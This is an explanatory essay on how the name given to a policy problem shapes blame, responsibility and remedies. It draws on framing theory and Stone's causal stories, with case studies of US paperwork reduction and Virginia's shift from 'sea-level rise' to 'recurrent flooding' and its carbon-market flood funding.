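# How the name given to a policy problem shapes blame and remedies, from flooding and climate to AI risk

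## What it means to name a policy problem

Problem definition is the part of policymaking in which people settle, or fail to settle, what is wrong, what causes it and what somebody should do about it. Political scientists and communication researchers study it because one harm can usually carry several accurate names, and people who start from different names tend to end up proposing different laws. The question has become a live one for advanced artificial intelligence, where people who want governments to act disagree about what to call the danger. A flood makes an easier starting point. Suppose that the streets of a coastal city go under water several times a year. One resident says that the city has a water problem, and she is right. Her neighbour says that it has a greenhouse gas problem, because warming raises the sea, and he is right too. Follow each name through and the two part company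 at every step:

| Name | Cause | Responsible party | Office in charge | Remedy | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water problem | Weak defences | The water authority | The water authority | Dikes, pumps, zoning | Dry streets |
| Greenhouse gas problem | Emissions | Emitters | The energy ministry | Carbon prices, caps, treaties | Falling emissions |

The difference matters most when judging success. An energy ministry could meet all its targets and this street would still flood next year, because emission cuts made now change sea level only over decades. A water authority could keep the street dry for thirty years without doing anything about the rising sea that will eventually top the dike. So the city may well need both remedies. Whoever picks one name selects some of the facts and leaves the rest for others to raise.

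Real disputes are messier than the one in this invented city. A name narrows the argument a good deal but doesn't settle it. People who agree that they have a "water problem" can still fight bitterly over whether to build higher dikes or zone houses off the low ground. Calling climate change a "greenhouse gas problem" likewise leaves open whether to blame the oil company, the power station or the driver.

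### Frames, names and definitions

Descriptions of this kind of selection usually start from a short article by the communication scholar Robert Entman. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them stand out in a text, so as to promote a certain view of the matter. Frames have four functions in his account: they define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the source, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, though many perform none, and a frame need not include all four. Neither flood name contains an explicit moral judgement, for instance, though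 most listeners will supply one. An authority that let its dikes decay looks negligent, while judgements of an emitter depend more on the listener.

Entman considers what a frame leaves out as important as what it includes. He observes that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, elites argued over whether to go to war soon or give sanctions more time, and tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Critics who favoured negotiation were outside the bounds of acceptable discourse, so journalists did not treat their view as news. Without publicity the view won few supporters, so elites faced no pressure to widen the choice, and negotiation stayed out of the debate without anyone having to refute it.

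A name is the short label people use for a problem, and it may be the smallest thing that can convey a frame. Entman borrows the example of "affirmative action" from the sociologist William Gamson. Once most people accept such a term, a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood.

A policy problem's label stands for a broader problem definition. Weiss (1989), in *The powers of problem definition*, describes it as a package of ideas that includes, at least implicitly, an account of causes and consequences and a theory of how to improve matters. Her case is the paperwork that the United States government demands of its citizens, a very different problem from flooding, but its definition has the same parts.

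From the 1930s until 1974, officials in Washington treated forms and surveys as a necessary part of sensible government. Under the Federal Reports Act of 1942, agencies decided for themselves what they needed to know. Officials considered the burden unreasonable only when two agencies asked the same people for the same information. They blamed poor coordination, and the remedy was a central check by the Bureau of the Budget. They thought that citizens who complained did not appreciate what government required. After 1974 a different definition of the problem prevailed. Politicians blamed bureaucrats for always asking for too much when left to themselves, and the remedy was a limit on the total burden each agency could impose. Congress wrote this view into the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980. In the new official vocabulary, tax forms, census questions and grant applications all became "paperwork",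 and anyone who filled one in incurred "burden", even a person applying for a benefit. Control over information also moved from the agencies to the Office of Management and Budget. Policy researchers call this a shift in policy venue, the venue being the committee, ministry, agency, court or treaty body with authority over an issue.

The test of success changed too. When President Ford ordered agencies in 1976 to cut their number of forms by a tenth, they often complied by stapling several short forms together into a longer one. He then asked them to cut the hours spent on paperwork instead. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing and Policy Making* (2018), a guide for advocates, gives a more serious example. Evaluators judged the American welfare reform of 1996 mostly by how many recipients went to work, which gave states a reason to push people into jobs whether or not the wages covered their needs.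 States would have had different incentives if evaluators had counted the families who left poverty. FrameWorks advises advocates on wording, so its examples are better as illustrations than as evidence, but this one shows why the test of success deserves its own column.

Some problems also acquire a trope, meaning a recurring image, figure of speech or stock phrase by which people recognise the issue. The "ozone hole" is the standard example. Entman lists stock phrases and stereotyped images among the features that researchers can use to detect a frame in a text. Tropes and the frames around them can outlive the dispute that produced them. According to *Second Only to Nuclear War*, a history of climate diplomacy, scientists presented climate change with Cold War themes that recalled human extinction shortly before a 1988 conference in Toronto. The book traces the underlying frames to earlier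 arguments over the ozone hole and over nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow a nuclear war.

### Salience and responsibility

"Salience" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Entman defines salience within a message as making a piece of information more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A writer can do this through placement, repetition or a familiar symbol. But readers may miss even a heavily stressed idea if their existing beliefs leave no place for it, and they may notice a single passing mention if it fits those beliefs.

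The other use of "salience" concerns whole issues. In its work on nuclear weapons, Chatham House, the London policy institute, distinguishes public salience, which is ordinary people's awareness of an issue and concern about it, from political salience, which is the importance policymakers and political elites give it. Each can raise the other. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American campaigners presented above-ground nuclear tests as a danger to health, using a survey of more than 320,000 children's milk teeth from St Louis that found dangerous levels of strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that causes cancer. Chatham House credits the campaign with a major role in persuading President Kennedy to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty still allowed underground testing, so it was roughly the remedy one would expect for a fallout problem but a weak one for an arms race.

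Attribution of responsibility is the judgement of who caused a problem and who ought to fix it. These may be different parties, and *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (Iyengar, 1989) distinguishes causal responsibility from responsibility for treatment. Iyengar studied how residents of Suffolk County, New York, assigned both for poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism, using questionnaires before and after they watched videotapes on those issues. The flooded city shows why the distinction is useful. If the flooding is called a water problem, one body both caused the harm and must repair it. If it is called a greenhouse gas problem, emitters caused it, but the duty to act falls on governments that may have no authority over most of them. Judgements of either kind rest on what the political scientist Deborah Stone calls a causal story, a claim about who or what caused a harm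 and whether anyone meant it.

### Equivalence and emphasis

Researchers use "framing effect" for two quite different findings, which causes much confusion. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes between them.

Equivalence framing describes the same facts in different words. In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that programme A would save 200 people for certain, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72% chose A. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under A 400 people would die, while under B there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would; 78% chose B. Both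 programmes save 200 people on average, and they differ only in that B is a gamble. People were more willing to take that gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths rather than lives saved.

Emphasis framing stresses different facts about the same issue. Druckman cites work by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault on government spending for the poor. Respondents tended to support the spending when the question presented it as a better chance for poor people to get ahead, and to oppose it when the question presented it as a cause of higher taxes. Both descriptions can be accurate, but neither implies the other.

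The distinction between the two kinds of framing is not always clear. In an old survey, 36% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters to send home the news as they saw it. The figure was 73% when the interviewer first asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. The wording was the same both times, yet Druckman places the effect closer to emphasis framing because the earlier question had brought fairness to mind.

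The two flood names are a case of emphasis framing, which affects how to judge people who respond to them. Druckman holds that a competent preference should not depend on arbitrary features of a description. A person in the disease experiment who switches programmes when "200 saved" becomes "400 dead" fails that standard, but a person who warms to carbon prices after hearing about emissions may have taken a relevant fact into account. Druckman finds isolated cases of incompetence in the evidence he reviews, but concludes that citizens mostly use frames in a well-reasoned way. The distinction also means that the disease experiment should not be used to predict the likely effect of a new policy name, because the experiment held the facts fixed and a new name usually doesn't.

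Not every frame takes hold. Guber and Bosso (2012) explain in *Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse* that frames have the most effect on unfamiliar and technically difficult issues. They are weaker when they clash with an audience's values or party loyalties or come from a source the audience distrusts, and an appealing counterframe can cancel much of their effect. Politicians and their opponents choose names with this in mind. When the George W. Bush administration named two of its 2003 initiatives "Clear Skies" and "Healthy Forests", environmental activists attacked the names as euphemisms for a policy that served industry.

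### Three claims to test

It is tempting to go straight from "the name matters" to "a better name would get a better policy". That step runs together three claims, and the evidence has to test them separately:

1. A name changes how much attention a problem gets.
2. A name changes whom people blame for it.
3. A name changes which remedy a government adopts.

Any of these could hold without the others. Attention need not favour a particular remedy. Chatham House notes, in the context of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, that greater public salience sometimes makes people view nuclear weapons more favourably and at other times increases demand for arms control. Blame need not decide the remedy either. Residents of the flooded city might hold emitters entirely at fault and still vote for the dike, since their mayor can build one. A remedy may also be adopted long after the problem is redefined,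 if at all. In Weiss's paperwork case, policy and procedure took four to seven years to catch up with the new definition even though opposition was weak or nonexistent, and a carbon price would presumably face much more.

No single kind of evidence can establish all three claims. Theory can explain why a name would shift blame or move a file from one ministry to another, but not how large the shift would be. Case studies follow a real problem over years and can show a remedy being adopted, but much else changes in the meantime. Weiss acknowledges this difficulty. The paperwork definition caught on after Vietnam and Watergate had soured the public on government, when the White House, Congress and business groups each had something to gain from it and determined advocates were promoting it. We can't observe the same period with the old definition still in use. Experiments can make a similar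 comparison on a small scale by assigning wordings at random, so they provide the best evidence on blame and stated support. But the subjects are usually members of the public answering once, with no budget to defend or party leader to please. Official records, such as statutes, hearings and committee remits, show which words officials used, when they used them and which office took charge, but not whether the words influenced anyone. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience. The claim about adopted remedies is the hardest of the three to establish, because experiments rarely follow a problem as far as legislation, while case studies and records that do so can't rule out most rival explanations.

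## Theories of how a name leads to blame and a remedy

A name for a problem has no effect until somebody draws a conclusion from it. The best-known theory of how people do that is Deborah Stone's. It first appeared in *Political Science Quarterly* (1989), and a Princeton anthology later reprinted it as *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Stone, 2022). Stone thinks that people who fight over a policy problem are largely fighting over its cause, and that they compose causal stories strategically, considering who will have to pay, change or apologise if others accept the story.

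### One flood, four causes

Two questions sort the stories. Did somebody act on purpose, or was the action unguided? And did anybody intend the consequences? The answers give four types of cause:

| | Consequences intended | Consequences not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | Intentional | Inadvertent |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical | Accidental |

One night in the flooded coastal city, a storm pushes the sea into the harbour canal. When the water there reaches two metres, an automatic gate opens and lets it into the eastern district, which spares the centre. The eastern district was marsh until the council rezoned it for cheap housing twenty years ago. By morning four hundred houses are wet. Suppose everyone in the city accepts these facts.

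Calling a flood an accident attributes it to the storm. A textbook chapter on Stone's types, Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, lists floods, fires and hurricanes as accidents that are no one's fault. Nobody then has to answer for the flood itself, and residents will judge their officials by the rescue boats and relief payments.

The inadvertent story starts with the rezoning. The council rezoned the land on purpose to get houses built, but it didn't intend to cause a flood. In this story the planners are responsible, and the obvious remedies are stricter zoning and perhaps some money for people who bought in good faith. Someone who blames greenhouse gases is usually telling a much longer inadvertent story, in which people burned fuel to keep warm and the sea rose as a result.

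In the mechanical story, the gate did what its designers built it to do. The operator on the night shift decided nothing, so he is not to blame. Responsibility passes to the engineers who set the threshold at two metres, and they could change it within hours.

An intentional story adds the claim that the members of the water board knew which district would flood when they approved that setting, and that they approved it because property in the centre is worth more. The remedies are now lawsuits, dismissals and possibly a prosecution, although the water is as deep as it was in the accidental version.

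The boundaries between the types are less firm than they look in the table. The mechanical and intentional stories involve the same gate, and differ mainly in whether the teller traces the cause only to the machine or also to the people behind it. The textbook's own example of a mechanical cause is misclassified. It quotes Stone's description of mechanical causes as things that people have "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce certain consequences, and then offers the false missile alert that Hawaii sent out in 2018, when officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the slow correction. That example doesn't fit because nobody wanted the public to go on panicking. By Stone's two questions, a malfunctioning machine is an accident, or an inadvertent cause if its makers were careless, and it is a mechanical cause only when it does what somebody wanted. The distinction will matter for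 incidents in which an AI system does something that its developer neither asked for nor wanted.

Knowing about a harm is also different from intending it. The textbook's examples of intentional causes are companies that put profit ahead of controlling pollution and cigarette makers that kept selling after receiving evidence of harm. Strictly, the cigarette makers wanted sales, and lung cancer was a side effect. Much of the politics of blame concerns this distinction, because a single memo in a company's files can lead people to see a side effect as a calculated risk.

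People retell real floods in the same way. In 1972 a coal company's waste dam gave way above Buffalo Creek in West Virginia and 125 people died. The company called it an act of God. Etkin (2024), in *Disaster Narratives*, places Buffalo Creek under a narrative in which elites create disaster risk as they accumulate wealth and power at others' expense. *Narratives of disaster*, a review of how Western and Eastern cultures have made sense of catastrophes, argues that such narratives matter for which legal, policy and technological strategies people choose. Stone would expect this, though neither work gives the size of the effect.

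A problem's name limits the stories that speakers can comfortably tell about it, but they still have to tell one. "Water problem" fits all four stories about the eastern district. "Greenhouse gas problem" fits fewer, because the extra gas came from people, which rules out a pure accident.

### What the tellers gain

In Stone's account, people who get their causal story accepted can assign blame, so that somebody has to stop doing something, do it differently, compensate the victims or take a punishment. They can also authorise someone to fix the problem, who need not be the party blamed. If the flood is blamed on the rezoning, planning inspectors have a claim to take over. If it is blamed on the gate, hydraulic engineers have that claim, and if it is blamed on the water board, prosecutors do.

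The third gain is an alliance. When a flood is seen as an accident, a tenant in the eastern district, a farmer with salt in his fields and an insurance company have little in common, and the tenant and the insurer may be fighting over a claim. If all three blame the same culprit, they have a reason to take legal action together. Stone adds that causal stories can also protect an existing order, so the water board is likely to blame the weather.

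People can also use the accidental story to keep a harm out of politics altogether. John Kingdon, who studied how health and transport issues reached the attention of officials in Washington, distinguished conditions, which people put up with, from problems, which they have come to believe they should do something about. For example, seawater in the street can remain a condition for a century.

Kingdon thought that people make this move by comparing a condition with their values, by comparing it with how others are doing, or by putting it in a different category. His example of changing the category is public transport for disabled people. A city that treats it as a transport problem can cheaply provide a van that passengers book by telephone, but one that treats it as a civil rights problem has to put lifts in its subway stations. This is about as direct a link from category to remedy as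 this literature offers, but it didn't produce a settled policy. Weiss cites Robert Katzmann's study of the case, in which officials and lobbyists went back and forth between two competing definitions for many years.

### From a name to an office and its tools

Blaming somebody doesn't change a law. For that the problem has to reach an office with power to act, and the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones have the standard account of how it gets there. They use two terms, policy venue and policy image, the second meaning the way people understand and discuss a policy. Their account implies a route from a name to a remedy in three steps:

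1. Governments and legislatures divide their work by subject, so the name of a problem goes some way towards deciding which committee or ministry has jurisdiction.
2. Jurisdiction gives the people in that venue control. They choose the witnesses, commission the studies and write the first draft.
3. When they write it, they mostly reach for instruments that they already have. Tax committees write tax credits, public works departments pour concrete and courts award damages.

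Scholars know least about the third step. Peters complains in *The Problem of Policy Problems* that policy design scholars have well-developed ideas about instruments but much less developed ideas about the problems those instruments are for.

Nuclear power in the United States is the classic case. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for what became their main book, Baumgartner and Jones write that Americans in 1955 were convinced that "atoms for peace" would make electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later they were just as convinced that nuclear power was dangerous. *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems* dates the Atomic Energy Commission's control of the policy from 1947 to 1974 and describes the arrangement as a subsystem, a close network of agency officials, key members of Congress and interest groups that resists outside influence. As long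 as people saw reactors as a technical means to cheap power, few outsiders had a reason to interfere. Once people saw them as a danger to the public, other committees, regulators and courts could all claim authority over part of the policy. Baumgartner and Jones call what follows "subsystem collapse". In a passage that Hudson reproduces in *Subsystem collapse*, they write that moving an issue to a new venue "can lead to dramatic reversals in policy outcomes".

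Image and venue affect each other. People who lose in one venue look for another, and redescribe the problem so that the second venue will take it. Once it does, its members call different experts and publicise a different image. This seems realistic, but it makes the theory hard to test, because image and venue tend to change together. Other things change too. For example, reactors became much more expensive to build in the 1970s, so it is hard to say what a frightening image alone would have done to a cheap and profitable industry.

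### The paperwork case

The American government's paperwork shows the three steps more clearly than reactors do. Weiss found that before Gerald Ford became president in 1974, only the small business committees in Congress used the language of paperwork reduction. They held hearings in 1965–66 and again in 1971 "to rail against paperwork", but they had no jurisdiction to act on the problem, and little came of the hearings. Meanwhile, the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service, which reported every two years on federal statistics, was still writing in 1971 about the growing need for better statistics.

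After 1974 the Government Operations committees in both chambers held hearings on the burden every year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) won control of the subject, and its remedy was a budget. Under a 1979 executive order, each agency would receive a fixed number of "burden-hours" a year for asking the public questions. A statistics office would probably not have thought of this remedy. Weiss compares this to Martha Derthick's study of social security, where defining policy as a series of technical questions about social insurance also redistributed power among the people involved.

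Kingdon's distinction between conditions and problems fits the case well, because the amount of federal paperwork had hardly changed. The number of federal reports that the budget office approved stayed at about 5,000 a year for 35 years, rising when the government imposed economic controls and falling when the controls ended. Hours spent on the forms rose from 110 million in 1968 to 168 million in 1973, but fell to 122 million in 1974, before the President and Congress took up the issue in earnest. No crisis drew attention to it either. The figures leave out the tax authority and the bank regulators, which were exempt from review, so they would not show a rise in those agencies' demands, but nobody gave Congress systematic evidence of such a rise.

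The new definition still needed a number. Congress had created the Commission on Federal Paperwork in December 1974, and its staff found that a count of reports excited nobody. They tried counting sheets of paper, then measuring the height of a stack of all the forms, and finally settled on a cost of more than $100 billion a year, or about $500 for every person in the country. The Commission said a substantial portion of this was unnecessary. Weiss remarks that nobody knew what portion, but that $100 billion was self-evidently too much.

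Support for the old definition "turned out to be an inch deep", in Weiss's phrase, and the officials who stood to lose gave up the main argument almost at once. The Central Intelligence Agency told the Senate that the intelligence community fully supported the aims of paperwork reduction, but objected to the provisions that would affect its own work. The head of the Energy Research and Development Administration called the goal "laudable" and warned that the procedures could severely hinder his agency. Both had accepted that federal questions were a burden and were asking for exceptions. The government's chief statistician argued that the problem had two sides, and reminded his readers how bitterly people had complained during the oil embargo that the government knew too little about energy, but this made no difference.

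This case shows all three of Stone's gains. Bureaucrats got the blame, OMB became the fixer, and the allies included small firms, the Chamber of Commerce and the council representing the heads of state school systems. Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act in 1980, and President Carter signed it even though five cabinet secretaries pleaded with him not to. The Act required OMB to cut the hours of burden by a quarter and ended the tax authority's exemption. OMB and the General Accounting Office (GAO) later put the savings at up to 300 million hours, but they were also the offices that had gained control. Weiss judged the new definition analytically superior to the old one but thought it had damaged expertise, rationality and trust in government.

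### Remedies in search of a problem

So far the argument has run from name to remedy. In 1972, Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen gave a reason to doubt that order with their garbage can model of organisations. In the model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a decision arise more or less independently. Each occasion is a can into which people throw the problems and solutions they already have in mind, including solutions they want adopted whatever the problem is. Somebody then matches one of these solutions to a problem in the can, and the solution shapes the problem's name. A blunter version of the objection leaves out chance and holds that people choose the name that suits their interests. On this view, a firm that builds dikes will say that the city has a water problem.

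Much in the paperwork case supports this. Ford addressed Congress on regulatory reform in October 1974 and only gradually made paperwork part of it. Many of his other proposals then stalled in Congress or in the independent agencies, whereas the White House had considerable control over paperwork. OMB and GAO officials welcomed more leverage over the agencies. Republicans saw a way to restrain the bureaucracy, and Democrats could oppose big government without attacking any particular programme. Weiss says that sponsors often promote a favoured solution by stressing how important the problem is, and that these sponsors did so. The case also fits Stone's account, in which politicians choose causal stories to gain an advantage.

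The best reply is that a name chosen out of self-interest can still be a cause of what happens next. Ford, his budget office and the business lobbies had to win over people they didn't control, and they presumably chose "paperwork" because they expected it to persuade those people. Business owners must have disliked federal forms in 1965 too, so their interest can't by itself explain a law that passed in 1980. The agencies adopted the new vocabulary although they had good reason to resist it, and Carter, who was from the other party, extended Ford's definition against the wishes of much of his own cabinet. Weiss accordingly treats problem definition as sometimes a starting point for policy and sometimes a weapon or a result, so the same definition can be an effect in 1974 and a cause in 1980.

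The reply is good but incomplete. Politicians' interests did change in those years, as the public soured on government. Nothing in the case rules out the possibility that the agencies would have lost control of their questionnaires even if Ford had campaigned against "wasteful surveys" or "government snooping". Students of international relations have the same difficulty with ideas in general, which Yee discusses at length in *The causal effects of ideas on policies*. An idea that circulated before a similar policy may have had no effect on it.

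### Bacchi's critique

The political theorist Carol Bacchi rejects an assumption shared by both sides of that argument, that the problem and the remedy are separate and one can come first. She starts from a proposal and works back to the problem it implies, asking "What's the problem represented to be?" When a government offers women training courses so that more of them will get well-paid jobs, the proposal makes their lack of training the problem, whatever the minister calls it, and leaves out how employers hire and promote. Likewise, a bill to raise a dike by a metre makes flooding a problem of wall height.

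Bacchi accepts that the houses are flooded, but argues that they become a particular kind of problem only through what people propose to do about them. If she is right, advocates who search for a better label are focusing on the wrong thing. They also have less choice than they suppose, because their own proposals will contain assumptions so familiar that nobody chose them. Bacchi further asks where a representation of the problem came from, what it leaves unquestioned and whom it harms.

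Even if most of this is right, names can still matter, because a definition can exist before any particular proposal and outlast several. In the mid-1970s members of Congress who agreed that paperwork was a burden introduced quite different bills. One would have given the job of clearing forms to GAO if OMB couldn't keep firm control of the agencies. Another would have made every committee cut back the reports required in its own field. A third offered citizens an income tax credit of 10, 20 or 30 cents for each item of information they supplied. If the problem existed only inside the proposal, these bills would have addressed three unrelated problems, and it would be odd that their sponsors thought they were on the same side.

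Bacchi could answer that the bills share a representation, since all of them treat government questions as a burden on citizens and none addresses what the answers are good for. That seems right, and it brings her close to Weiss, for whom a definition was more than a label. They differ from the advocates of better wording mainly on whether anything changes when somebody replaces the label and leaves the proposal alone. Bacchi gives a good reason to expect little change. A city that renames its dike bill a "climate resilience" bill still builds a dike. But the new title might bring the bill before another committee or win it other allies, and the text may then soon change.

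### Telling cause from effect

The two accounts do predict different things, at least in outline:

| What to look at | If names shape remedies | If names follow remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The name spreads before anyone drafts the measure | The measure and its sponsor are there first |
| Range of proposals | People who share the name propose different measures | The same measure keeps turning up under new names |
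| The losing side | Opponents start to use the name and argue for exceptions | Each side keeps the name that suits it |
| After the sponsor leaves | Successors with other interests keep to the definition | The name lapses with the interest behind it |
| A new name with the same interests | The responsible office or the remedy changes | Policy stays where it was |

The second row is the most useful because it is easy to check and hard to explain away. If supporters of a tax cut recommend it in a boom because the government can afford it, and in a slump because the economy needs it, they chose the remedy before the problem, and the problem's name did not lead them to it.

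The paperwork case gives mixed results on these tests. The variety of bills, the agencies' surrender and Carter's enthusiasm suggest that the definition had some effect of its own. The order of events supports this less, since Ford wanted to rein in the agencies before he settled on their forms as the reason. The test in the last row is decisive, but this case can't settle it, because the interests and the public mood shifted at about the same time as the name. The nearest substitute for a controlled trial is to compare places where people call the same rising water by different names and see whether they build different things.

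## Case studies of flooding in Virginia and the Netherlands

Virginia and the Netherlands come fairly close to that comparison, since the sea kept rising in both places while the description of the problem changed. In 2012 Virginia legislators renamed a coastal problem partway through a session. Between 1996 and 2010 Dutch officials and their advisers presented flood safety to the public in three quite different ways.

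### A change of name in Virginia

Norfolk has the world's biggest naval base, and its low-lying streets flood when heavy rain coincides with a high tide. The sea there rose 14.5 inches (37 centimetres) between 1930 and 2010, according to Scientific American's *Whatever You Call It, Sea Level Rises in Virginia*. In early 2012, members of the state legislature, the General Assembly, proposed a study of how the rising water would affect the coast. Their draft used the term "relative sea level rise", which means a rise in sea level measured against land that may itself be sinking.

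Chris Stolle, a Republican delegate who worked on the proposal with the Democratic senator Ralph Northam, suggested "recurrent flooding" instead. He called "sea level rise" a "left-wing term" and said people cared about the floodwater coming through their door, according to comments Talking Points Memo collected from other news outlets. The legislature then approved the study, at a reported cost of $50,000.

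The final resolution, the Virginia General Assembly's *VA HJR50* (2012), uses "sea-level rise" six times and "recurrent flooding" once. Reporters nevertheless described the change in wording as the removal of a forbidden phrase, and Harper (2012), in *Lawmakers Avoid Buzzwords on Climate Change Bills*, incorrectly wrote that lawmakers "did away with all mention of sea level rise". The preamble cites a forecast of 2.3 to 5.2 feet of further relative sea-level rise by 2100, and the researchers' instructions end by asking for options for "adapting to relative sea-level rise". Legislators put the new phrase, "recurrent flooding", in the one sentence that states what the study is about, which is also the sentence most readers of a summary would see. The terms "climate change" and "emissions" do not appear in the text.

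It is less clear that the study needed the new name to pass. The Virginia Tea Party, a conservative group opposed to the spending, had denounced the "sea level rise" study as a waste of money and a scheme to control land and water use. Harper reports that legislators feared stirring up such activists. According to the voting record in LegiScan's *VA HJR50* (2012), the House of Delegates adopted the resolution by 95 votes to 2 in February and approved the final version by 94 to 0 in March. Both votes came after amendments in committee, so there is no vote on the original text for comparison. But five Democrats and two Republicans sponsored the measure, and while the study still had its old name, the Tea Party itself warned that legislators would pass it "without blinking" unless the group's members protested loudly. The new name probably made a small study safer for Republicans to support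 rather than saving it from defeat.

North Carolina had a much worse fight over sea-level rise that same year. Its Coastal Resources Commission advised coastal communities to plan for up to 39 inches by 2100. According to Scientific American, the Republican legislature, backed by developers, first barred the commission from planning for anything beyond the historical rate and then told it to study the question for four more years. Virginia's wording may not explain the difference, because the North Carolina forecast could have affected where people built, while Virginia's legislators were only asking for a report.

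### From a study to duties

The Virginia Institute of Marine Science, a state research institute, did the work. Mitchell, Hershner and colleagues (2013), in *Recurrent Flooding Study for Tidewater Virginia*, wrote freely about sea level rise under their neutral title. They expected flooding to get worse over the next 20 to 50 years, and warned that many of the available responses would take 20 to 30 years to plan and carry out. They made five recommendations to the state:

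1. Begin comprehensive planning with coastal localities immediately.
2. Identify and collect the missing data on flood risk.
3. Take the lead, since floods cross local boundaries and localities do not feel able to deal with everything themselves.
4. Commission a review of what local governments may legally do, then pass any law they need.
5. Develop a strategy that ranks areas partly by risk and examines the cost and feasibility of the options in each.

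None of the five deals with emissions. The study groups its options under retreat from the shore, accommodation (people stay but change how they live) and protection by engineering, all of which adjust the coast to the water. The legislators had asked for options of this kind, so the absence of emission cuts doesn't mean the researchers considered and rejected them.

In 2012 the Institute led the work, with help from a university, the regional planning commission and, on request, state agencies. The Virginia General Assembly's *VA SJR3* (2014) cited the Institute's report in setting up a joint subcommittee on recurrent flooding. Its members elected Stolle, the delegate who had renamed the problem, as chairman (Virginia General Assembly, *2014 Interim Executive Summary of the Joint Subcommittee*).

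A law passed a year later, described in LegiScan's *VA SB1443* (2015), requires localities in the Hampton Roads region around Norfolk to include strategies against "projected relative sea-level rise and recurrent flooding" in their long-term plans. Within three years, a statute included both "sea-level rise," the phrase Stolle disliked, and "recurrent flooding," his own. Five bodies, including the Institute and the state's emergency managers, must give the localities technical help.

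Localities also wanted money. Consultants had recommended more than $140 million of floodgates, pumps and other works for just four Norfolk neighbourhoods, and the city expected to pay about 35% of the cost of any federally funded project. Local officials hoped the study would persuade legislators to contribute, but a right to technical advice did little to cover these costs.

### Carbon money for flood defences

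Virginia gained a regular source of money by acting on the other definition of the problem. In 2020 the General Assembly passed the Clean Energy and Community Flood Preparedness Act, which took the state into the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI). RGGI's member states cap carbon dioxide from their power stations and sell allowances at quarterly auctions, and a plant's owner needs one allowance for every ton emitted. The Chesapeake Climate Action Network (2020), a campaign group, supported the act. In its statement, Harrison Wallace, the Virginia director of its Action Fund, compared the state to a house in a storm and said the legislature was reinforcing the foundation "while addressing the core cause of the storm itself".

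Northam was governor by then, and one of the act's sponsors, Lynwood Lewis, had also sponsored the 2012 resolution. So politicians who had accepted the neutral name could still return to the cause of the flooding when they had the votes.

Auctions from 2021 to 2023 raised $827 million, according to WVTF's *Virginia is back in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* (2026). Of this, $372.5 million went to the Community Flood Preparedness Fund and $413.9 million to home energy efficiency (VPM, 2026). These shares, 45% and 50%, match the formula in Mountain Media News' *Virginia set to rejoin RGGI*. The rest paid for climate planning and administration.

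Emissions from the state's power plants fell by 22% during the three years and began to rise again after Virginia left. The fall would be a reasonable test of the carbon price, although other things affect emissions too. It is almost no use for judging whether the act reduced flooding in Norfolk's streets, because the act helps them only through the grants.

Because carbon auctions funded the grants, a dispute over electricity bills put them at risk. Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, campaigned for governor on leaving RGGI, which he called a hidden tax, and in 2023 the state's Air Pollution Control Board voted to withdraw. The withdrawal stopped new auction money for flood works. Youngkin was still willing to spend on disasters. He proposed putting $102 million from a December auction into a disaster relief fund, according to The Daily Climate's *Virginia Democrats push to rejoin carbon market*,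 though critics said that state law reserved the money for flood preparedness and other purposes. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Virginia’s Biennial Budget Includes Record Investments for Resilience* describes a budget in which legislators put money into the flood fund but did not require the state to rejoin RGGI. Flood spending evidently had more support than the carbon charge that had funded it.

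Environmental groups sued over the withdrawal. In November 2024 a judge ruled it unlawful because the legislature had joined the programme and the board couldn't undo that decision. The state appealed but dropped the appeal in early March 2026 under Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, as the Virginia Conservation Network's *Virginia Rejoins RGGI* recounts.

By then the legislature had also taken the decision away from the board. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Virginia Rejoins RGGI* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, explains that a February act let the head of the environment department restore the programme without the board's approval or the usual public consultation. According to RGGI (2026), Virginia returned on 1 July 2026, with 11.48 million allowances for the rest of the year and places in the auctions of 9 September and 2 December.

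Virginia is now diverting some of the revenue to a new credit on electricity bills, meant to offset a monthly charge of $13, according to WTVR's *Virginia rejoins Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative with new bill credit*. Dominion Energy's customers were paying about $4 a month when the state left the initiative. Officials promise record investment in flood resilience, but the flood fund may not receive its former 45% share of the revenue.

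Supporters and opponents of RGGI, a carbon market, describe it in terms that suit their case. In WVTF's *Advocates say RGGI money will help flood prevention projects and energy efficiency* (2026), a campaigner from the League of Conservation Voters presents it as a way to prevent "catastrophic flooding before it happens". Ryan McDougle, the Republican leader in the state Senate, calls it "just a tax on Virginians". By 2026, supporters of this climate programme were promoting it as flood protection, after supporters of a flood study had avoided a climate word in 2012.

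### Three Dutch announcements

Dutch governments have been more willing to mention the climate in their flood plans, at least when newspapers were covering it heavily. In a study written with Daan Boezeman, Art Dewulf and Katrien Termeer, Vink (2015, *Navigating frames*) compared three official announcements, each proposing a national strategy against flooding.

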